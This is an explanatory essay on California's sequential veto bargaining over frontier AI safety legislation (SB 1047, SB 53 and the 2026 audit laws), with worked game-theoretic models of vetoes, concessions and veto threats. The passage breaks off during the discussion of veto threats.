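# Veto bargaining and the drafting of frontier AI safety laws

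## How does a governor's veto work, and which California bills are at issue?

In veto bargaining, one side proposes a text and the other can only accept or reject it. When a legislature writes a bill that a governor must sign or veto, political scientists call the legislature the proposer and the governor the vetoer. If the governor vetoes the bill, the existing law, called the status quo, stays in force. The legislature can write another bill the next year, when it knows something about what the governor will refuse. Bargaining that continues in this way is called sequential veto bargaining.

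California has gone through several rounds of veto bargaining over the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener had written to prevent catastrophes involving such models. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill on the same subject, SB 53. In September 2026 he signed two laws on outside audits of AI and told a state agency to study further safety requirements, some of them similar to those in SB 1047. Did the veto and Newsom's stated reasons for it shape these later texts, and which of the original safety provisions survived?

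### From passage to signature

A California bill goes to the governor once the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate have passed the same text. Under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, the governor can sign the bill into law, veto it by returning it with any objections to the house where it began, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature when the deadline passes. The third outcome is uncommon, according to the September veto tally by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters (2024).

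The governor ordinarily has 12 days to sign or veto a bill, but most bills fall under the longer periods that apply after the Legislature adjourns for the year. In 2024 the Legislature passed about 1,200 bills, and Newsom acted on nearly 1,000 of them after it had adjourned. In an odd-numbered year the governor has 30 days from the start of the recess, a period that ended on 13 October in 2025 (Micheli, 2025, *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions*). An even-numbered year closes the two-year session and has fixed dates. In 2026 the last day to pass bills is 31 August, and the last day to sign or veto them is 30 September (California State Senate, 2026).

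SB 1047 followed the even-year schedule. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, as the final text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows. It reached the governor on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a day before the deadline. From 1 September of an even-numbered year, the constitution bars both houses from passing new bills, with exceptions such as urgency measures and tax levies. Wiener therefore had no ordinary way to answer the veto with an amended bill that autumn, and SB 53 dates from January 2025, in the next session.

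A governor also has to accept or reject most bills as a whole. The state constitution lets the governor reduce or remove individual appropriations of money while approving the rest of a bill, but the governor cannot remove other provisions this way. Newsom therefore could not have signed SB 1047 without the parts he disliked, and enacting only the parts he accepted required a new bill.

Vetoes are routine. By Micheli's count, Newsom vetoed 123 of the 917 bills he received in 2025, or 13.4 percent, compared with an average of 15 percent over the past decade. In 2024, he vetoed about 16 percent.

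### Overriding a veto

The Legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the membership of each house votes for the bill, which takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. An absence has the same effect as a vote against the bill. In models of veto bargaining, the override pivot is the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds.

The California Legislature does not have to consider a vetoed bill. Micheli (2025), in *Considering vetoed bills in California*, explains that the Legislature's rules allow 60 calendar days to do so, not counting recesses, and that in even-numbered years the chance ends on 30 November, when the session expires. In those years, members have gone home by the time the governor finishes vetoing bills, so they would have to recall themselves to Sacramento to vote.

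Accounts date the last successful override of a California governor's veto to either 1979 or 1980, depending on whether they count vetoes of single appropriation items. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last override of a whole bill to July 1979, when the Legislature enacted a measure on the sale of insurance by bank holding companies over Governor Jerry Brown's objections. In February 1980, the Legislature overrode Brown's veto of a single appropriation item. No other override had occurred in the 45 years before Micheli wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021) cites a count by the Senate's research office of 8,710 vetoes over four decades without an override.

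Attempts to override a veto are nearly as rare as successful overrides. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto* (2012) describes a failed effort over a bill on keeping state parks open, so CalMatters (2024) was not quite correct when it reported in October that legislators had not tried since 1979.

CalMatters found that about 90 percent of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support, enough to override. In February 2026, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 California legislative session* (2026), so they could override a veto in both houses without Republican votes. They would be overriding a governor of their own party, though, and Dan Schnur, a politics professor whom CalMatters interviewed, attributed lawmakers' reluctance to party loyalty and self-protection.

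SB 1047 was in a weaker position for an override than most vetoed bills. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly members in favour, six short of the number needed. An override would have required winning new supporters as well as recalling the Legislature. The veto was final in practice, and the remaining route was a successor bill, meaning a later bill on the same subject. According to CalMatters, Sacramento lawmakers usually try again the next session and often tailor the new text to avoid another veto.

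### The veto message

The governor returns a vetoed bill to the Legislature with a veto message, a letter explaining the decision. The house that receives the bill enters the governor's objections in its journal. Most of Newsom's messages are short and follow a set form: a line returning the bill, a summary of what it would do, his objections and a closing sentence declining to sign.

Veto messages differ a good deal in how much a legislator could learn from them. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) collects that year's Senate messages. Newsom rejected a bill on technical help with organic waste as "unnecessary and duplicative of existing efforts," which gives its author little guidance for revising it. His message on a bill to give hospitals five more years to meet earthquake standards was more useful. He objected that any hospital could apply, and said he would want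 extensions limited in scope and granted case by case to hospitals with a demonstrated need and a clear path to compliance.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), a letter to the Senate, is longer than most veto messages. In it, Newsom objects to how the bill chose which models to regulate but agrees that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He ends by committing to work with the Legislature on another approach.

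Article IV, section 10 of the California Constitution does not require a governor to stand by the objections in a veto message, or the Legislature to answer them. Newsom could still sign a provision he had criticised, or veto a second bill that met all his objections. A veto message can influence later drafting only by informing legislators, and how far they should believe it is a separate question.

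### What counts as a frontier model, and as a catastrophe

The California bills identify frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a foundation model as one that has broad training data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary steps of arithmetic. Later training by the developer, such as fine-tuning, counts toward the total.

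SB 1047 had rules for large computing clusters, defined as those with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of theoretical speed.

SB 1047 used the name "covered model" and the same figure of 10^26, but also required that the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model at a cost above $10 million. SB 53 has no cost requirement and instead places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," which are those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

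All of these definitions use computing power as a proxy for danger, but a model above the threshold may be harmless, and one below it may still be capable of serious damage. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the threshold by regulation every year, starting by 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, and the Legislature decides whether to make them.

The California bills address much larger harms than the errors and biases that other AI laws cover. SB 1047 called the harms it covered "critical harms." They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person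 did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

SB 53 uses a narrower and more exact term, "catastrophic risk." It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with one of the same kinds of weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Both texts exclude harm from information readily available elsewhere. SB 53 also does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

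### Liability and transparency provisions

A liability provision sets a duty of care or conduct and makes a developer liable in court for breaching it or for harm. SB 1047, for example, required developers to take reasonable care to keep their covered models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The developer could also owe damages. A court could compare the developer's safety plan with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models to decide whether it had taken reasonable care.

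A transparency provision requires a developer to publish or report its practices but doesn't dictate them. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and how it responds. The company chooses the thresholds and the response. If it fails to publish the framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

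The distinction is a little blurred in practice. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which makes the framework enforceable, though the developer still writes it. SB 1047 had transparency provisions too, such as a duty to publish a redacted safety plan. It also required a yearly audit of the developer's compliance by an independent third party.

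### The sequence of events

After the veto and before SB 53, a group of experts that Newsom had convened published a report on frontier AI policy. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the new law as building on the report's recommendations.

The audit laws of 2026 are SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Later the same month, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which instructs the Government Operations Agency to carry out the audit laws by set dates and to recommend stronger ones, but puts no new duties on AI developers. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported the order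 as a revival of parts of the vetoed bill.

The agency's recommendations, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced in November, are not law either. They would need legislation, which a different governor will probably sign or veto, since CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) notes that 2026 was Newsom's last full year in office.

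| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | The expert group publishes its report on frontier AI policy |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs the audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom issues Executive Order N-9-26 |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom's office publishes recommendations for next steps |

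## Why would a legislature pass a bill that gets vetoed, and why concede afterwards?

In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill that Newsom vetoed, and it then passed a milder one. Both decisions need explaining. If the Legislature knew what Newsom would sign, it could have sent him that bill the first time and saved a year. And if a veto reliably brings a milder bill, governors have a reason to veto bills they find acceptable, so it isn't obvious that a legislature should answer a veto with a concession, meaning a change toward what the vetoer wants.

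Political scientists have studied both questions with small mathematical models. In the simplest model, the legislature knows the governor's preferences exactly, and vetoes never happen. Vetoes and concessions appear only in models where the legislature has to guess those preferences.

### One offer and no secrets

The original model was about school budgets. In some US states, officials propose a school budget and the district's voters accept or reject it, but the voters can't propose their own. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that this gives whoever writes the proposal a kind of monopoly. Voters who want a middling budget can only choose between the proposal and whatever the law provides if the proposal fails.

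Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review the versions that later researchers built for Congress and the president. These apply to a state legislature and a governor with little change. Policy is a point on a line, which for AI safety might run from no duties on developers to very strict ones. Each side has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and likes other policies less the farther they are from it. Call the status quo q, the governor's ideal point p and the legislature's ideal point c. Suppose q < p < c, so both sides want more regulation than exists and the legislature wants more than the governor does.

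The governor signs a bill if it is at least as close to p as the status quo, q, is. The governor therefore signs anything between q and 2p − q, which is as far above p as q is below it. The legislature knows this and sends the bill it likes best within that range, min{c, 2p − q}, which is its own ideal point, c, if the range reaches that far and the top of the range otherwise.

Suppose the status quo is q = 0, the governor's ideal point is p = 0.4 and the legislature's is c = 1. The governor will sign any bill up to 0.8, so the legislature sends 0.8. The governor is indifferent between that bill and the status quo because both are 0.4 from the governor's ideal point, and the model assumes that an indifferent governor signs. If p were 0.6, the governor would sign any bill up to 1.2, and the legislature would get its ideal point of 1. If p were 0 or less, the governor would reject every bill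 that the legislature preferred to the status quo, so passing one would be pointless.

None of these cases produces a veto, but without the veto power, the legislature in the first example would have enacted 1 instead of 0.8. *Models of Veto Bargaining*, a chapter of Cameron's (2000) book on presidential vetoes, calls this mechanism "the power of anticipated response." Because a governor who never vetoes anything may still have shaped every bill, the number of vetoes is a poor measure of a governor's influence.

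The model also implies that the proposer can demand more when the status quo is worse for the governor. If q falls from 0 to −0.1 while p stays at 0.4, the most the governor will sign rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this effect that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some local tax without asking them. If officials need approval for every dollar, a rejected budget means no school spending at all, and they can use that threat to pass a very large budget. For frontier AI bills, the status quo in 2024 was no state law on the subject. A governor who thought that was bad would have accepted a stricter bill than one who was comfortable with it.

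When overrides are possible, a bill becomes law if either the governor or the override pivot, the legislator whose vote decides an override, prefers it to the status quo. If the pivot's ideal point is o, the best bill for the legislature is min{c, max{2p − q, 2o − q}}. With q = 0, a governor at 0.3 would accept at most 0.6, while a pivot at 0.45 would accept up to 0.9. The legislature sends 0.9, and the governor signs it because a veto would fail and losing an override vote is at least slightly embarrassing.

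Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, warns that researchers have to establish whom the legislature is bargaining with before they apply any of these models. The legislature bargains with either the governor or the pivot, whichever is closer to its own position. When the governor is closer, a bill written to satisfy the governor cannot win an override vote, and probably nobody will call one. California looks like this case, since SB 1047 lacked the votes for an override and successful overrides are almost unknown there. Party loyalty could also make overrides rare, even where the votes exist, but either way the legislature has to satisfy the governor.

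### Why repetition alone changes nothing

*Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo 2002) shows that if the legislature knows the governor's preferences, even a patient governor gains nothing by vetoing the bill at 0.8 and waiting for a better one next year. Suppose the legislature has two chances to pass a bill. At the second, it sends 0.8, which leaves the governor exactly as well off as the status quo does. A governor who vetoes the first bill therefore gets the status quo for a year and then something worth no more than the status quo, so the governor signs 0.8 at once.

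The same reasoning works backwards from any final year, and Primo extends the result to bargaining with no final year. The result holds however patient either side is. In many repeated games, players can sustain other outcomes by threatening to punish each other, but here neither side can make the other worse off than under the status quo, because the governor can always veto and the legislature can always decline to pass a bill.

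When policy varies along a single line, the result also holds if a majority of voters replaces the governor. Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, show that it can fail when those voters decide several issues at once. Repeated bargaining can then help the proposer a great deal, because voters accept proposals worse than the status quo for fear that a different majority will approve something even worse. With three or more issues and an odd number of voters under majority rule, outcomes typically approach the proposer's ideal point as the voters become more patient. A governor does not face this threat, because a vetoed bill does not become law unless the veto is overridden.

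With full information, then, the California sequence should not have happened. In 2024, the Legislature would have passed the strictest bill that Newsom would sign, whether that was something like SB 53 or another bill.

### A governor the legislature cannot read

Cameron and McCarty add a little uncertainty about the governor's preferences. The governor is one of two types, extreme or moderate, and knows which, but the legislature does not. The extreme type has an ideal point of e, and the moderate type has an ideal point of m. The extreme type is far from the legislature and close to the status quo, so an extreme governor wants very little regulation. In their worked example, q = 0, e = 0.25, m = 0.6 and c = 1.

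The extreme type will sign anything up to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The moderate type will sign anything up to 1.2, which includes the legislature's ideal point. Only two bills are worth considering: a soft bill at 0.5, which both types sign, and a tough bill at 1, which only the moderate type signs. A bill between these would lose the extreme type's signature and give the legislature less than it could get from the moderate type. The distances between each outcome and each ideal point are as follows.

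| Outcome | Extreme governor (0.25) | Moderate governor (0.6) | Legislature (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (0) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Soft bill (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Tough bill (1) | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |

Let π be the probability the legislature assigns to the governor being extreme, and suppose for now that the legislature has only one chance to pass a bill. The soft bill is certain to become law and leaves the legislature 0.5 from its ideal point. The tough bill leaves the legislature at its ideal point if the governor is moderate, and 1 away from it if the governor is extreme and vetoes the bill, so the average distance is π. The tough bill is the better choice if π is below 1/2, and the two are equally good if π is exactly 1/2.

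A legislature passes a bill that gets vetoed because the bill was a reasonable bet that failed. If π is 0.3, the legislature should send the tough bill and expect a veto three times in ten. The veto is still a waste, because the legislature and an extreme governor would both have preferred a bill at, say, 0.4 to no bill.

The gamble becomes more attractive as the two sides move apart. If the legislature's ideal point is 0.5 or lower, it has no reason to gamble, because both types will sign its favourite bill. The toughest bill the moderate type will sign is 1.2, and a legislature whose ideal point is at or above that level gambles whenever π is below about 0.58. Cameron and McCarty therefore predict more vetoes when the legislature and the executive are expected to be further apart.

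The table also shows that only the moderate governor gains from the legislature's ignorance. The soft bill is 0.1 from the moderate governor's ideal point, instead of 0.4. The extreme governor is no better off, because the bill and the status quo are both 0.25 from that governor's ideal point. A moderate governor would therefore like to look extreme, and could try to do so by making threats before the bill passes or by vetoing it.

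In this model the legislature is the uninformed side, but a governor may also have trouble judging a bill, particularly a technical one. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who knows which policies are workable and picks one, and a responder who may not be able to tell whether it is a good one. In one example, with eight workable policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder understands the proposal, the proposer offers something that benefits both sides about 84 percent of the time, but the responder approves only 34 percent of proposals. If the responder approved everything, the proposer would have reason to offer self-serving policies, so a responder who cannot evaluate proposals rejects most of them. A governor can therefore have good reason to veto a bill that he or she would have liked after fully understanding it. Informing the governor better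 can benefit both sides, mainly because more proposals pass. The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 could have served that purpose.

### What a second chance changes

If a legislature has only one chance to pass a bill, it cannot concede after a veto. Suppose instead that it may get a second chance. After a veto, the effort collapses with probability ρ, the breakdown probability, and the status quo stays. This covers anything that can stop a second try, such as the bill's author leaving office, supporters losing interest, or other business taking up the session. With probability 1 − ρ, the legislature sends one more bill.

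A legislature might plan to pass the tough bill at 1 first and, if the governor vetoes it, the soft bill at 0.5. This plan works only if two conditions hold.

The moderate governor has to be willing to sign the tough bill. Signing leaves this governor 0.4 from the ideal point. A veto brings the soft bill, 0.1 away, with probability 1 − ρ, and the status quo, 0.6 away, with probability ρ. The average distance after a veto is therefore

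0.1(1 − ρ) + 0.6ρ = 0.1 + 0.5ρ.

Signing is at least as good as vetoing if 0.4 ≤ 0.1 + 0.5ρ, that is, if ρ is at least 0.6. The general condition is ρ ≥ [c − q − 2(m − e)] / [2(e − q)]. Cameron and McCarty give the same condition, although the inequality just before it in their review is missing a minus sign. If ρ is lower, so that a second bill is more likely, a moderate governor who knows that the second bill would be the soft one will veto the tough one and wait.

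The legislature also has to prefer this plan to sending the soft bill at the start, which would leave it 0.5 from its ideal point for certain. Under the plan, a moderate governor signs the tough bill and the distance is 0. An extreme governor vetoes it, after which the legislature ends at 0.5 with probability 1 − ρ and at 1 with probability ρ. The average distance is

π[0.5(1 − ρ) + ρ] = 0.5π(1 + ρ).

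This is no more than 0.5 if π ≤ 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 1 there is no second chance, and the limit on π is 0.5, as before. At ρ = 0.6 the limit rises to 0.625, so the prospect of a second try leads the legislature to open with the tough bill even if it thinks the governor is somewhat more likely to be extreme than moderate.

When both conditions hold, only the extreme governor vetoes, so the legislature learns from a veto that the governor is extreme. It then concedes because it knows that the tough bill cannot pass and the soft one can, not to reward the governor or give in to pressure.

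### Vetoes of bills the governor likes

The result above holds only if the breakdown probability is at least 0.6. Below that, a vetoed bill is likely enough to return that the moderate governor has a reason to cast a strategic veto, which means rejecting a bill the governor prefers to the status quo in order to get a better one later. Cameron and McCarty discuss strategic vetoes in a version of the model with many possible ideal points, but the two-type example also produces them.

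Suppose ρ is 0.3 and π is 0.1, so a second try is likely and the governor is probably moderate. A moderate governor would have reason to abandon a strategy of always signing the tough bill or always vetoing it. If moderate governors always signed, the legislature would take a veto as proof that the governor was extreme and send the soft bill next, so a moderate governor could reduce the average distance from 0.4 to 0.25 by vetoing. If they always vetoed, the legislature would learn nothing from a veto and send the tough bill again. The veto would then only risk losing the bill, and the average distance would be 0.46, compared with 0.4 from signing.

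In the stable outcome, which lies between the two, the moderate governor vetoes one time in nine. Of 100 governors facing this bill, the 10 extreme ones veto it and so do 10 of the 90 moderates, so half of all first vetoes come from governors who preferred the bill to the status quo. After a veto, the legislature therefore thinks the two types are equally likely and is indifferent between sending the tough bill again and softening it. It softens the bill with a probability of 2/7, just enough to keep the moderate governor indifferent between signing and vetoing the first bill.

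Strategic vetoes explain why a legislature might be slow to concede. A governor might veto a bill because it is unacceptable or because they hope for a better one, and they have the same reason to call it unacceptable in either case.

When a vetoed bill can return more easily, the veto does the governor less harm and is weaker evidence of the governor's preferences. Cameron and McCarty report Cameron's argument that a minor bill was lucky to reach the governor at all and seldom gets a second try, while a major bill has powerful supporters who will keep it on the agenda. Important bills should therefore have low breakdown probabilities. The results below are for the two-type example with π fixed at 0.1 and different values of ρ.

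| Breakdown probability | Governor vetoes the first bill | Vetoed bill returns | Returning bill is the soft one | Governor vetoes the returning bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 90% | 7% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 70% | 29% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

These figures match the general predictions in Cameron and McCarty's review. If the two sides disagree, important bills are more likely to be vetoed, to return afterwards, and to be vetoed again, and they return with smaller concessions. The two-type example has only one possible concession, so concessions become less frequent rather than smaller. With many types, the second bill differs less from the first.

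A low breakdown probability helps the governor as well as supporters of a vetoed bill, so it is not necessarily a reason for them to hold firm. The legislature can keep asking for the tough bill and a moderate governor can keep turning it down, which prolongs the status quo. In the model, an extreme governor facing a bill with a breakdown probability of 0.1 will probably leave office with no bill signed, even though a soft bill was available from the start.

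A governor has no reason for a strategic veto at the last opportunity, because there is no later bill to improve. The legislature knows this and asks for somewhat more, but in the version with many types, the increase is too small to offset the drop in vetoes. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session. The end of a session is the last opportunity only if the bill cannot start again in the next one. SB 1047 reached Newsom at the end of a session, but he had more than two years left in office and the Legislature was free to return to the subject in January. For that bill, the model's last opportunity was closer to the end of Newsom's term.

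These models treat a bill as a single point on a line. A real AI safety bill combines liability provisions, audits, reporting duties and rules about who is covered, and a governor may dislike one of them much more than the rest. Cameron and McCarty think that most predictions of the simpler models would still hold with several dimensions, but they leave open what happens when a veto has to signal preferences on several issues at once. A one-dimensional model can predict that a successor bill will move toward the governor, but not which provisions the bill's author will give up.

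### When the second bill is the tougher one

A legislature that starts with a tough bill would like a moderate governor to believe that the bill is its final offer. But the governor can foresee that the legislature will want to send a softer bill after a veto, so the legislature would do better if it could commit in advance to not softening the first one.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) works out the best result such a legislature could achieve. The legislature offers a menu of policies instead of one bill, and the governor picks one or vetoes them all. Legislatures do something like this when they authorise spending up to a limit and let the executive decide how much to spend. A bill that lets an executive agency set a technical threshold is a limited menu of the same kind.

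Suppose the status quo is at 0, the legislature's ideal point is at 1, and the menu is everything from 0.6 to 1. A governor with an ideal point of 0.8 chooses 0.8. One at 0.4 chooses 0.6, the nearest policy available. One at 0.2 vetoes, because the status quo is closer to 0.2 than 0.6 is. In general, a governor vetoes if their ideal point is below half the menu's minimum.

How low the minimum should be depends on which governors are likely. Suppose the legislature removes an interval from the middle of the menu. Governors with ideal points in the lower half of the interval move down to its bottom end, and those in the upper half move up to its top end. If ideal points become less common the further they are from the status quo, more governors move down than up, so the legislature loses by removing anything. It should then offer every policy between 0 and 1. Any governor with an ideal point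 in that range gets exactly the policy he or she wants, even though only the legislature can make proposals. A legislature that is very averse to risk should also offer that full range. If instead ideal points become more common toward 1, and the legislature cares only about the average outcome, it should offer only its own ideal point.

The same analysis implies that a governor who probably agrees with the legislature should get less discretion. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the legislature gives discretion only to avoid a veto, and a friendly governor is less likely to cast one. In the usual theory of delegation, by contrast, a principal gives more discretion to an agent who shares its goals, because the agent's expertise is useful and the agent is unlikely to misuse it.

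*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that even a legislature that sends one bill at a time and can't bind itself can sometimes do this well, by putting its bills in an unexpected order. In the model, the legislature can keep proposing indefinitely, and both sides are patient, so delay matters little to them. The paper's two-type example requires the extreme governor to be willing to sign something beyond the moderate governor's ideal point. The earlier values of 0.25 and 0.6 do not allow that, so here the extreme governor is at 0.4 and the moderate one at 0.7.

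The extreme governor will now sign anything up to 0.8. The legislature would like to get 0.8 from the extreme governor and 1 from the moderate one, but the moderate governor prefers 0.8 to 1 and would pretend to be extreme. The legislature can either send both types 0.8 or offer a menu of 0.4 and 1. The moderate governor is 0.3 from each option and is willing to take 1, while the extreme governor takes 0.4. On average, the menu is better for the legislature if the probability that the governor is moderate is above 2/3.

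It doesn't work to send the two items as separate bills, with the tough one first. If only the moderate governor would sign the bill at 1, the legislature would learn from a veto that the governor is extreme. It would then send 0.8, the most it can get, instead of the planned 0.4. The moderate governor foresees this, and so vetoes the bill at 1 and waits for 0.8.

If the legislature reverses the order, it first sends a bill at 0.4, or slightly below to allow for delay. The extreme governor signs, since this is almost exactly what he or she wants, and the moderate governor vetoes it. After a veto, the legislature knows the governor is moderate and sends a bill at 1. It has no reason to soften that bill later, because an extreme governor would already have signed the first one. The moderate governor can expect nothing better and signs. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. It works because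 a governor can find a bill too weak as well as too strong. It is impossible in haggling over a price, where every buyer would take the low first offer.

In this example, the legislature leapfrogs from the start only if the probability that the governor is moderate is in a middle range. If that probability is lower, the legislature starts tough and then softens, as usual. If a moderate is very likely, it proposes 1 first and, after a veto, chooses at random between softening and leapfrogging. In the more general version with many possible ideal points, the legislature can come close to the result of the best menu if that menu is an unbroken range ending at the legislature's ideal point.

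The same assumptions also allow other outcomes. In one, both sides expect the legislature to keep softening its bills, and it does so quickly enough that most governors get roughly what they want. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to norms, meaning shared expectations about how the bargaining will go. Under an unfavourable norm, a legislature can be worse off with many chances to propose a bill than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ali and colleagues single out Cameron and McCarty's prediction that Congress makes concessions in repassed bills as overlooking leapfrogging.

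A tougher bill after a veto would count against the simple account of concessions, but a softer one, such as SB 53 appears to be, fits both that account and Ali and colleagues' model, which also permits steady softening. Their model assumes that a signed bill settles the matter for good. But a legislature can amend a law the year after a governor signs it, and a governor who expects that may be reluctant to reveal any preferences by signing a weak first version. Ali and colleagues leave that case to future work.

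### Several bills and one governor

A governor deals with many bills over a term, and vetoing one can affect what the legislature proposes in another. McCarty (1997), in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, models an executive who uses vetoes to build a reputation. Each bill gets only one chance, but the executive's ideal point stays the same throughout, so the legislature can learn something from an early veto about which later bills the executive would accept.

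The first two-type example shows how this works. Suppose there are two separate bills, each with a status quo of 0. The governor's ideal point is either 0.25 (extreme) or 0.6 (moderate), and the chance of the extreme type is 0.1. On the last bill, the legislature sends 0.5 if it thinks the governor is extreme and 1 if it thinks the governor is moderate. A moderate governor who is taken for extreme therefore gets a last bill that is 0.1 from their ideal point instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.3. If the earlier bill is also at 1, vetoing it leaves the outcome 0.6 away instead of 0.4, a loss of only 0.2. The moderate governor therefore gains overall if the veto convinces the legislature that they are extreme.

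The legislature can prevent this by making the earlier bill attractive enough to sign. A bill at 0.9 is 0.3 closer to the moderate governor's ideal point than the status quo. That gain equals the benefit of looking extreme, so the governor is indifferent, and the model again assumes that an indifferent governor signs. The moderate governor therefore gets an early bill at 0.9 and a late one at 1. McCarty describes the early period as a honeymoon, after which the executive's influence declines. As the end of the term approaches, fewer bills remain on which a tough reputation could help the governor, so the legislature has less reason to accommodate the governor.

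With full information, by contrast, the length of the bargaining makes no difference. Cameron and McCarty note Primo's suggestion that term limits might therefore have little effect on an executive's veto power. But term limits do matter when the legislature has to guess the executive's preferences, because everyone knows when the executive's reputation will stop being useful.

The honeymoon effect requires a large expected distance between the two sides, and Cameron and McCarty consider it unlikely when one party controls both branches, as Democrats did in Sacramento throughout the period of the AI bills. But party is only a rough guide to distance on a new subject, and the Legislature and Newsom may have been further apart on frontier AI than on most issues. If they were, the AI bills that reached him in 2026, his last full year in office, should have conceded less to him than SB 53 did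 in 2025.

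## What can a governor's stated reasons tell the legislature?

In the models so far, a legislature learns about a governor only from signatures and vetoes. Real governors also threaten vetoes while a bill is still moving and explain their vetoes in messages. These statements carry no direct penalty, and a governor who wants a softer bill has reason to sound hard to please. A legislature should therefore believe such statements only where a governor who exaggerated would end up worse off.

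### Threats before a bill passes

Matthews's *Veto Threats* (1989) analyzes how far a legislature can trust a governor's warning before a bill passes. In his model, the governor makes a nonbinding statement, the legislature writes one bill, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Cameron and McCarty simplify the model to four types of governor. A recalcitrant governor wants no more regulation than the status quo and vetoes any bill the legislature would want to pass. Extreme and moderate governors want some regulation but would veto the legislature's ideal bill, which an accommodating governor would sign.

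The table illustrates this with invented numbers, with the status quo at 0 and the legislature's ideal point at 1. The moderate governor is now at 0.4 rather than 0.6, and so would veto a bill at 1.

| Type | Probability | Ideal point | If nobody speaks | If the governor speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrant | 10% | −0.2 | Vetoes a bill at 0.8 | Threatens, vetoes a bill at 0.5 |
| Extreme | 30% | 0.25 | Vetoes a bill at 0.8 | Threatens, signs a bill at 0.5 |
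| Moderate | 20% | 0.4 | Signs a bill at 0.8 | Threatens, signs a bill at 0.5 |
| Accommodating | 40% | 1.1 | Signs a bill at 0.8 | Gives the go-ahead, signs a bill at 1 |

The four types of governor cannot all reveal themselves. If they all told the truth, the legislature would send an extreme governor a bill at 0.5 and a moderate one a bill at 0.8, the most that each will sign. But a bill at 0.8 is 0.4 from the moderate governor's ideal point, no better than the status quo, while a bill at 0.5 is only 0.1 away. The moderate governor would therefore claim to be extreme, and the legislature, foreseeing this, would not believe the claim.

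A cruder division of the four types can be stable. The accommodating governor says that the legislature's favourite bill is acceptable, and the other three types all make the same threat. The accommodating governor would not make that threat, because it would bring a bill at 0.5 instead of the preferred 1. The moderate governor prefers a bill at 0.5 to one that he or she would veto, and so makes the threat. Extreme and recalcitrant governors end up no better than the status quo whatever they say, so they gain nothing by switching.

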